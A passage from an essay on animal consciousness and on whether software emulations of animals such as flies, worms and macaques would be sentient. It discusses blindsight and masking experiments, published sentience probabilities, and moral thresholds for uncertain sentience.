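The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that the question of whether mice are conscious has an answer. In the 1990s he defended a higher-order theory that tied consciousness to a humanlike understanding of minds, which might have excluded even macaques. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019) he argues instead that a human experience is conscious when it enters a global workspace, the system that makes information available to the rest of the brain. Many animals have a similar system, but a mouse's may hold less and serve fewer kinds of thinking.

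Carruthers argues that each of us understands what "conscious" means from our own case, and that this understanding doesn't settle how closely another creature's workspace must resemble ours for it to be conscious. For many animals and their copies, there would then be no fact about whether they are conscious. People would have to choose the animal threshold, because no experiment could discover it.

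He doesn't think much is lost, because an animal's wants and aversions could matter morally whether or not they are conscious. Birch finds this hard to accept, because if unconscious aversions matter as much as conscious ones, a machine that had them would have a moral claim equal to an animal's even if it definitely felt nothing. Birch also thinks that people who expect science to replace "sentience" with several more exact terms can accept his range of realistic positions for now, since nobody has those terms ready.

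### Blindsight in monkeys

In the 1960s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz removed the primary visual cortex, or V1, from a rhesus monkey called Helen. A year later she still seemed completely blind. Humphrey (2025) recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that, as Weiskrantz's student, he sat and played with her and offered her treats for any attempt to use her sight, because he knew that an older pathway from her eyes to her midbrain was intact. Within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor, though when she was frightened she stumbled about as if in the dark.

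Weiskrantz later found the same ability in a man who was blind on one side after losing part of his visual cortex, and named it blindsight. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study* describes his "commentary keys", which patients pressed after each guess to show whether they had seen anything.

A monkey can't say what it sees, so researchers compare two tasks. One forces the monkey to choose where a target is, and the other also lets it respond that there is none. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig found that monkeys with V1 damage could locate targets on the blind side, but responded that there was no target there when they had that option. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) points out several flaws in this experiment. For example, the two tasks used different displays, and the monkeys did them months apart.

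Yoshida and Isa repeated the comparison with identical targets in the same session. They removed V1 from one side of the brain in two Japanese macaques and tested them more than a year later. In the forced-choice task, a target appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes-no task, sometimes no target appeared, and the monkey then had to keep its eyes still.

If a monkey detects a share *d* of the targets and guesses on the rest, its share of correct forced choices is *c* = *d* + (1 − *d*)/2. Rearranging gives *d* = 2*c* − 1, the share of targets it should find in the yes-no task if it detects them equally well there. As a control, the researchers showed very faint targets on the healthy side:

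| Target | Monkey | Correct forced choices | Expected in yes-no task | Found in yes-no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind side | T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Blind side | A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Faint, healthy side | T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Faint, healthy side | A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

With faint targets, the monkeys did about as well as the formula predicts. On the blind side they missed many targets that they could evidently locate, so poor eyesight alone does not explain the result. Reluctance to move does not explain it either, because a further analysis separated how well the monkeys detected targets from how willing they were to respond. However, when a monkey keeps its eyes still, it is trying to earn juice rather than describe what it sees.

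Other findings suggest that something is missing on the blind side. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, macaques searched a screen for a hidden area, and a visual cue told them when they had found it. They could learn from a cue on the blind side, but they kept searching after it appeared, as if unsure. In *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026) tested two monkeys three to four weeks after the injury. The monkeys rarely looked at targets that appeared on the blind side without warning. A signal that the target had arrived made them look more often, but they mostly looked late or in the wrong direction at first. The accurate responses that other researchers have seen months after injury may therefore depend on recovery or practice.

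The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks blindsight is very poor conscious vision. GY, a well-studied patient, compared a moving target to "a black shadow moving on a black background". Matthias Michel and Lau reply that GY reported nothing for still targets, but could respond to those too when forced to choose.

Humphrey used to think that Helen had no conscious access to what she saw. After rewatching his old films, he now suspects that she did, because she sometimes paused and leaned one way and then the other before going round an obstacle. He still thinks her vision lacked any felt quality. Frogs see with much the same midbrain pathway as Helen did, so he infers that there is nothing it is like for a frog to see, and probably nothing it is like for one to feel pain. But Helen's midbrain, unlike a frog's, had evolved to work with a cortex. Even Humphrey counts all mammals as sentient, so his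 argument doesn't exclude the mouse.

### Cues too brief to see

Blindsight experiments require an injured brain. Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, looked for unconscious sight in healthy monkeys. They first showed 36 people two treasure chests on a screen. A star appeared at one chest, and a reward was always in the other.

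When the star was easy to see, people soon learned to pick the opposite chest. In other trials, the star appeared for only 17 or 33 milliseconds, and a masking image kept people from noticing it. In those trials, they chose the correct chest less than half the time. If their brains had missed the star entirely, they would have been correct about half the time, so the unseen star must have drawn them towards the wrong chest.

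Rhesus monkeys showed the same reversal. They learned the rule when they had time to see the cue. With the brief cues they were right only 43.5% of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. Random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in 5,000 attempts. Ben-Haim and colleagues found the same reversal in the reaction-time task that Leonard Dung recommends for machines.

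In *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*, Crump and Birch describe two checks on whether the longer cues were simply easier to learn from. In one, the researchers told some people about the brief cues partway through. Many then began to see them and did nearly as well as with the long ones, although the cues had not changed. In the other, people knew the rule from the start, so they had nothing to learn, but they still did worse than chance when they failed to see the cue.

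The experimenters could not explain the cues to the four macaques in the study. Crump and Birch accept the comparison with people because human and macaque brains are so alike. They would not accept it for bees, for which they would want the same check across several tasks that Dung wants for machines.

Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, argues that the experiment is circular. The human results show that awareness goes with one pattern of responses in people, but the dispute is over whether an animal that responds the same way is also aware. He suggests that a long cue may be noticeable enough to enter working memory and override the reflex of looking towards a flash, without any awareness.

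He is right that the result would not persuade someone with no prior reason to think monkeys are conscious, but he accepts that his objection applies to any behavioural evidence from any animal. The experiment is still informative for people who already think monkeys are conscious, because it suggests that monkeys, like us, have two ways of processing what they see, and that only one lets a monkey use the cue to act against its first impulse.

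Birch notes that researchers had not managed to extend these methods to rats or mice, which rely far more on smell. In 2024 Samuel Gale and colleagues got masking to work in mice, but they were not testing for this reversal. The evidence from monkeys is therefore stronger partly because monkeys are better at tasks that involve looking at screens.

### What a copy would have to get wrong

Helen could cross a cluttered room, but it is still unclear whether she had any visual experience. The same behavior in an artificial monkey is even weaker evidence of experience, since its builders may have designed it to avoid obstacles. Its failures could be more revealing, such as doing worse than chance when a cue is very brief, because an engineer who wants a machine to find rewards has no reason to make it fail in that way.

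If researchers had a complete emulation of a macaque that nobody had adjusted to fit these experiments, they could flash cues of different durations at it and see whether its choices reversed at about the same duration as a living monkey's. They could also switch off its simulated V1 and check whether it located targets when forced to choose but treated many of them as absent when allowed to. If it did all this, it would probably have reproduced the division between two kinds of processing as well as the resulting skills.

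The same results would be weak evidence in a network trained on recordings of monkeys doing these tasks, because the network could have learned the mistakes from the recordings. The experiments are also about sight, and Birch thinks methods for separating conscious from unconscious feelings are much less developed. People with blindsight can sometimes guess correctly whether a face they say they can't see is happy or angry, but the face may give them a feeling they are aware of, and researchers cannot easily rule this out.

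### Artificial primates in 2026

No one has built anything that resembles a whole monkey. Researchers have modelled parts of one, most successfully its vision. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects could also predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to pictures. In 2019 DiCarlo's laboratory used a network of this kind to design images that made particular neurons in monkeys fire more strongly than natural images did. This control over a living brain is impressive, but the networks only process images.

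Other models start from anatomy. In 2018 Maximilian Schmidt and colleagues described a simulation of 32 areas of the macaque's visual cortex, with about 4 million simplified neurons and 24 billion connections. It represents each area by a patch of one square millimetre. A faithful emulation would need a map of the whole brain's wiring, and nobody has one for a monkey.

Researchers have also simulated monkey bodies. Naomichi Ogihara and colleagues published a model of a Japanese macaque's skeleton and muscles in 2009, and Ogihara's group later used a simpler model to study how these monkeys walk on two legs. Other researchers train networks to move a simulated monkey's arm. These bodies are tools for studying movement, and nothing in them corresponds to being hurt, hungry or lonely. The virtual rat, which can explore an arena and find treats, is closer to a whole animal than any of them.

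### The question that remains

If somebody built a complete artificial macaque, hardly anyone could dismiss it on the ground that macaques feel nothing. All five of Birch's positions on the brain allow for sentience in monkeys, including the one that excludes mice. A few people, such as Gutfreund, would say that science can't establish that even monkeys are sentient, but the practical case for treating them as sentient is as strong as it is for any animal in the series. If we accept that monkeys are sentient, the only remaining doubt is whether copying preserves their sentience.

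Part of that doubt is about engineering. Researchers can check whether the emulation has the right connections and chemistry, and whether it makes the same mistakes as a monkey. The rest is about whether even a perfect copy in software would feel anything. More research on monkeys may not answer that, because a monkey's computations never occur apart from its biology. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, thinks that only a deeper explanation of why a process is conscious at all could settle the matter, and no current theory provides one.

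## How doubt about an animal carries over to its copy

Even a perfect software copy of a fly might not feel anything, because the living fly may feel nothing or software may be unable to feel. Probability theory gives an exact rule for combining these two doubts, but the rule is easy to misuse because a person's opinion about whether flies can feel may be connected with their opinion about whether computers can.

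### The formula

The probability that a copy is sentient has two parts:

P(copy sentient) = P(animal sentient) × P(copy sentient if animal is) + P(animal not sentient) × P(copy sentient if animal is not)

Suppose someone thinks living flies have a 50% chance of being sentient. She gives a copy of a fly a 60% chance of being sentient if living flies are, and a 1% chance if they are not. Her overall probability that the copy is sentient is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.305, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that living flies are sentient.

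For an exact emulation, we can usually drop the part of the formula in which the animal feels nothing. The emulation performs the same computations as the animal's nervous system, so if those computations don't make the animal sentient, we have no reason to expect them to make the software sentient. The exceptions are cases in which something other than the likeness to the animal might produce feeling. For example, the builders might have added a large trained network, as some people did with the game-playing flies. Some panpsychists, who think that consciousness is a basic property of matter, could also hold that a computer has experiences whatever program it runs.

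This part of the formula, the possibility that the copy feels something although the animal doesn't, matters more at the lower stages. If worms have a 7% chance of being sentient and the 60% and 1% from the example still apply, it adds about 0.009 to a worm copy's 0.042, an increase of more than a fifth. If mice have a 90% chance, it adds only 0.001 to a mouse copy's 0.54.

### Published probabilities

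Few researchers have published probabilities that particular animals are sentient, and those who have tend to distrust them. In 2019, four researchers at Rethink Priorities disagreed about whether to publish any. Marcus Davis and Peter Hurford gave probabilities. Daniela Waldhorn would only sort animals into verbal categories, with fruit flies under "probably yes" and *C. elegans* under "probably no". Jason Schukraft declined to give estimates because he feared readers would copy them into spreadsheets without the caveats. Even Davis thought his ranking of the animals was more useful than his numbers, and that putting the numbers straight into a cost-effectiveness calculation was "probably foolhardy".

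Rethink Priorities nevertheless built on these opinions in a larger project on comparing the welfare of different species, which ran from May 2021 to October 2022 according to Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*. The method is in Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*:

1. Duffy started from the 2019 opinions of Davis, Waldhorn and Hurford, giving each a third of the weight. She converted Waldhorn's verbal categories into ranges of probability.
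2. She took a table in which reviewers had judged whether each animal has each marker. "Likely yes" became a probability between 75% and 100%, "lean no" one between 25% and 50%, and so on. "Unknown" became zero.
3. A program used these probabilities to decide at random which markers the animal has, and repeated this 10,000 times.
4. Each time, it compared the animal's total with the total for processes that can happen unconsciously in people. A higher total raised the starting probability, and a lower one reduced it.

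The results include no mice or primates, so pigs and cows are the closest stand-ins. The range in the table leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the simulated results.

| Animal | Average before markers | Average after markers | Median after markers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0–0.268 |
| Fruit fly | 0.425 | 0.451 | 0.329 | 0.067–0.919 |
| Bee | 0.450 | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.038–0.905 |
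| Black soldier fly | 0.457 | 0.294 | 0.218 | 0.079–0.574 |
| Cow | 0.850 | 0.910 | 0.945 | 0.712–0.990 |
| Pig | 0.850 | 0.925 | 0.973 | 0.737–0.990 |

The markers changed most of these averages only slightly, so the figures largely reflect the opinions of three people in 2019. The markers' effect is small partly because Duffy chose to dampen it with an exponent of ¼, which turns a twofold difference into a factor of about 1.2. She calls the choice somewhat arbitrary and says that ½, which would give a factor of about 1.4, would have been equally justified.

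Most of the worm's average comes from converting Waldhorn's "probably no" into a probability of 10% to 35%. The other two researchers had put the worm below 2%. A third of the midpoint of Waldhorn's range is 7.5%, which is almost all of the worm's starting average. The median of 0.4% is closer to what most of the simulations produced.

The two flies show how much these estimates depend on what scientists have studied. They started with almost the same probability, because nobody had given an opinion on black soldier flies in 2019 and Duffy used the fruit fly's. The fruit fly's probability then rose a little while the black soldier fly's fell by a third, probably in part because a marker nobody has looked for counts as absent. In the 2019 review, Rethink Priorities found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of markers that were unknown for an animal and the share the animal had. *C. elegans*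 was an exception, because scientists have studied it intensively and still found few markers, so its low figure is not just due to a lack of research.

Salmon come out at 0.451, the same as fruit flies. This result also depends on borrowed opinions, because the starting probability used for salmon was the one for crabs. The tie therefore doesn't show that an emulated fish would have no better claim to sentience than an emulated fly.

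Surveys give different numbers because they measure how many people hold a view, not how probable each person thinks it is. The survey of philosophers, for example, measures how many of them think that flies or worms are conscious. Similarly, in a survey of members of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, 67% said that machines such as robots definitely or probably could be conscious in the future.

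### Why multiplying the two doubts can go wrong

Multiplying the probability that an animal is sentient by one's overall confidence that computation is enough for feeling gives the correct probability for the copy only if the two opinions are independent. For the fruit fly, this means that learning whether flies are sentient would not change one's view of computation. With 60% confidence in computation and Duffy's average for the fly, the multiplication would give 0.451 × 0.60, or about 0.27.

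Two hypothetical researchers, Anna and Ben, each divide their belief among eight views. The views differ on which animal in the series is the lowest that is sentient, and on whether the right computations are enough for feeling or a living body is also needed. The weights below are invented for illustration.

| Lowest sentient animal | Anna: computation suffices | Anna: living body needed | Ben: computation suffices | Ben: living body needed |
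|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Fly | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Mouse | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Primate | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If worms are sentient, so are flies, mice and monkeys. The probability that a living fly is sentient is therefore the sum of all the weights in the worm and fly rows, which is 0.70 for both researchers. They also agree about every other living animal, and both are 60% confident that computation suffices.

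For an exact copy, we count only the views on which computation is enough for sentience. Anna's probability that a copied fly is sentient is therefore 0.05 + 0.25, or 0.30, and Ben's is 0.10 + 0.40, or 0.50. Multiplying 0.70 by 0.60 gives 0.42, which is wrong for both of them.

| Stage | Living animal | Animal × 0.60 | Anna's copy | Ben's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
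| Fly | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mouse | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Primate | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Multiplication gives Anna too high a probability that the copies are sentient, because all her doubts about software come from views on which feeling depends on life and even a fly or a worm can feel. Much of her reason for thinking that flies are sentient is therefore also a reason for thinking that their copies are not. Ben's main reason for thinking that flies are sentient is that a fairly simple computation is enough for sentience, and a copy would perform that computation too. For the primate, multiplication gives the right answer because neither Anna nor Ben doubts that the living animal is sentient.

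Real people could reason either way. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith ties minds to processes such as metabolism, so someone who agrees with him has a reason to doubt that software is sentient, and that reason doesn't apply to flies. Klein and Barron are closer to Ben, since they argue that insects have experiences because of what their brains do.

The formula is correct, but it requires the probability that the copy is sentient *if the animal is*. For a fly, this is 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43 for Anna and 0.50 ÷ 0.70 = 0.71 for Ben. The mistake is to use 0.60, their confidence in computation before they assume anything about flies.

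Someone who accepts Duffy's average for fruit flies and is 60% confident that the right computation is enough for sentience could give a perfect fly copy any probability of sentience from 0.05 to 0.45. The low figure applies if the two beliefs overlap as little as possible, and the high one if they overlap completely. The same calculation gives 0.53 to 0.60 for a pig and 0 to 0.07 for a worm. The connection between the two beliefs therefore matters most for the fly, where scientists are most evenly divided about the living animal. A survey that asked the same experts both questions and reported how their answers were related would be more useful here than two separate surveys.

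All these figures are for exact copies. They would need to be lower still for an emulation with important parts missing, or for an artificial fly trained by imitation.

### New evidence about living insects

The formula for the probability that a copy is sentient includes the probability that the animal is, so an experiment on living flies should also change what people think about emulated ones. Duffy's figures may already need updating, because they start from opinions given in 2019, three years before the experiments on bumblebees weighing heat against sugar and on flies learning across a gap in time.

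If new experiments convinced both researchers that living flies are sentient, they would discard the views on which only mice or monkeys are, and scale up the remaining weights to add up to 1. Anna's probability that a copied fly is sentient would rise from 0.30 to 0.43, and Ben's from 0.50 to 0.71. Weaker evidence that raised their probability for the living fly from 0.70 to 0.80 would raise Anna's for the copy to 0.34 and Ben's to 0.57. Each extra ten percentage points for the living fly therefore adds about four points to Anna's probability for the copy and seven to Ben's. Multiplying the living fly's probability by 0.60 to get the copy's would instead add six for both.

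The same discovery would also change Anna's and Ben's confidence that copies of other animals are sentient, sometimes in the opposite direction. For a copied monkey, Anna's confidence would fall from 0.60 to 0.43, because the views she had discarded were all ones on which computation is enough for sentience. Ben's would rise from 0.60 to 0.71. These changes depend on the example's assumption that the evidence gives equal support to every view on which flies are sentient. Real experiments may support some of those views more than others. If researchers traced a fly's reaction to harm to a particular circuit and showed that the pattern of signals was what mattered, Anna might reasonably shift some weight towards computation as well.

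If evidence persuaded both researchers that flies feel nothing, the probability that an exact copy is sentient would drop to zero. Anna would also become certain that computation is enough for sentience, because none of her remaining views requires a living body. It would be absurd for evidence about flies to settle that question, which is a good reason for a real person to give every serious view some weight.

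Evidence that living flies are sentient would do much less to raise the probability that an artificial fly trained by imitation is sentient. If someone thought the artificial fly had only a 5% chance of being sentient even if living flies are, raising the probability for living flies from 0.70 to 0.80 would raise the probability for the artificial fly by half a percentage point.

### How probable is probable enough?

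Even when people agree on a probability, they still need a cut-off to decide which copies to take seriously. If they count anything with at least a 0.5 chance of being sentient, Anna would count the living fly, but among the copies she would count only the primate and the mouse, which is at exactly 0.5. Ben would also count the copied fly. If both had simply multiplied, they would have put the copied fly at 0.42 and left it out, wrongly in Ben's case. With a cut-off of 0.001, both would count every animal and every copy in the series, including the worm.

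The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that a being deserves moral consideration if it has at least a one in a thousand chance of being conscious. They treat consciousness as a stand-in for whatever makes a being matter morally. They compare the case to drunk driving, which is wrong because it carries a small chance of killing someone, even though most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. In the same way, they say, a small chance that there is someone to harm should matter. They chose one in a thousand to be generous to sceptics, and would themselves go lower. Philosophers who think we may ignore very small risks usually set the threshold between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion.

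Sebo and Long argue that a being with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sentient deserves some consideration, though not necessarily the same treatment as a person. This might mean giving its interests a thousandth of the weight they would otherwise have. Not every action that affects such a being calls for concern. If Anna's copied worm has a 0.05 chance of being sentient, and an experiment has a one-in-a-hundred chance of hurting it if it is sentient, the chance of harm is 0.0005, which is below the one-in-a-thousand threshold.

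Even the artificial worm is hard to exclude at this cut-off. Starting from Duffy's average of 0.068, someone could exclude it only if they were less than 1.5% confident that a copy of a sentient worm would also be sentient. With the median of 0.004, they would need to be less than 25% confident. The chance that the copy is sentient even though living worms are not, which can usually be dropped from the formula, also matters here. If that chance were 0.2%, it would be enough on its own to put the copy over the cut-off. But many programs might have a 0.2% chance of being sentient for reasons unrelated to worms, so a cut-off this low does little to separate artificial animals from other software.

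A more common objection is that small probabilities of sentience would dominate our decisions once we multiplied them by large numbers of beings. Clatterbuck gives an invented example in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*. For the same cost, someone could either raise the welfare of 100 million shrimp from −0.01 units each to zero, or raise that of 1,000 people from 10 units each to 50. Suppose shrimp have a 0.1 chance of being sentient. For each choice, Clatterbuck calculates the total welfare if shrimp are sentient and if they are not, then averages the two totals, weighted by their probabilities. Helping the shrimp gives 10,000 units. Helping the people gives −50,000, because the shrimp, if they are sentient, would still be suffering by a total of a million units.

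With these numbers, the shrimp take priority whenever their chance of being sentient is above 4%. With a thousand times as many shrimp, that threshold would fall to 0.004%. Software makes the problem worse, because anyone with enough computers can run the same emulated worm a billion times.

*Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* applies this reasoning to microbes. It concludes that, on the assumptions behind Rethink Priorities' welfare figures, effects on microbes far outweigh effects on nematodes, which in turn far outweigh effects on humans. Sebo jokingly calls the microbe version of the argument "Pascal's bugging". In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out that there are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had a 10% chance of having a millionth of a person's sentience, their interests would together count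 about a hundred times as much as humanity's. One of the two authors is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve the priority they usually get, while the other would rather give up or qualify the principles that lead to that conclusion.

This is a serious objection to adding up expected welfare, but a weaker one to a low cut-off, because a cut-off only determines which beings count at all. Clatterbuck's shrimp have a 10% chance of sentience, so they would pass a cut-off a hundred times higher than Sebo and Long's and still outweigh the people. A low cut-off does bring in many more beings, often with probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Choosing between 0.07 and 0.004 for worms hardly matters to someone using a cut-off of 0.5, but it makes a large difference to someone multiplying the figure by a billion.

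Clatterbuck suggests that a person's attitude to risk could change the result even if we don't assume that human welfare matters more. Someone who most wants to avoid the worst outcome, in which vast numbers of shrimp are suffering, would favour the shrimp even more strongly. Someone who dislikes wasting effort would favour the people, because helping the shrimp has a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Someone who distrusts uncertain probabilities would either help the people or pay for research on shrimp. For artificial worms and flies, someone with this last attitude would favour studying the living animals before spending much on protecting the copies.

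Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) sets no numerical cut-off and uses only the grades of sentience candidate and investigation priority. An animal can be a candidate even if its probability of sentience is well below 0.5, as long as there is positive evidence that it is sentient. Candidates don't automatically take priority because they are numerous. Birch thinks people must consider which precautions would be proportionate for a candidate, and he would leave that judgement to panels of ordinary citizens informed by experts. He accepts that the panels might sometimes decide to do nothing. If dust mites turned out to be candidates, for example, there might be no reasonable way to help them.

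This is more workable than a cut-off of 0.001, but it relies heavily on words such as "realistic" and "proportionate". Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that no citizens' panel would demolish London to prevent the deaths of its insects, and ask what in Birch's principles explains this. They also ask why he dismisses plant consciousness as speculation but takes midbrain theories seriously.

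Lakhany makes a similar point in the form of a dilemma. Birch accepts that it is reasonable to believe that all living things are conscious, yet he requires a kind of evidence that people who believe this consider irrelevant. Without that requirement, every living thing would be a candidate and the category would be useless as a guide, but by keeping it he takes a side in a dispute he meant to stay out of. Birch answers that someone can believe all living things are conscious while admitting that the evidence is not yet good enough to base policy on. That seems right, though it means his test is not neutral between theories, and it is hard to see how a useful test could be.

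Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that one way to make "realistic" more definite would be to count an animal as a candidate if more than 20% of academics in the relevant fields gave it more than a 20% chance of being sentient. The same test could apply to copies, and the result would depend on how opinions were spread as well as on their average. An emulated fly would pass if 30% of experts were certain it was sentient and the rest were certain it was not, but it would fail if every expert gave it a 15% chance. An emulated worm would also fail if only 10% of experts were certain it was sentient and the rest were certain it was not, even though the experts' average estimate would be a hundred times Sebo and Long's cut-off.
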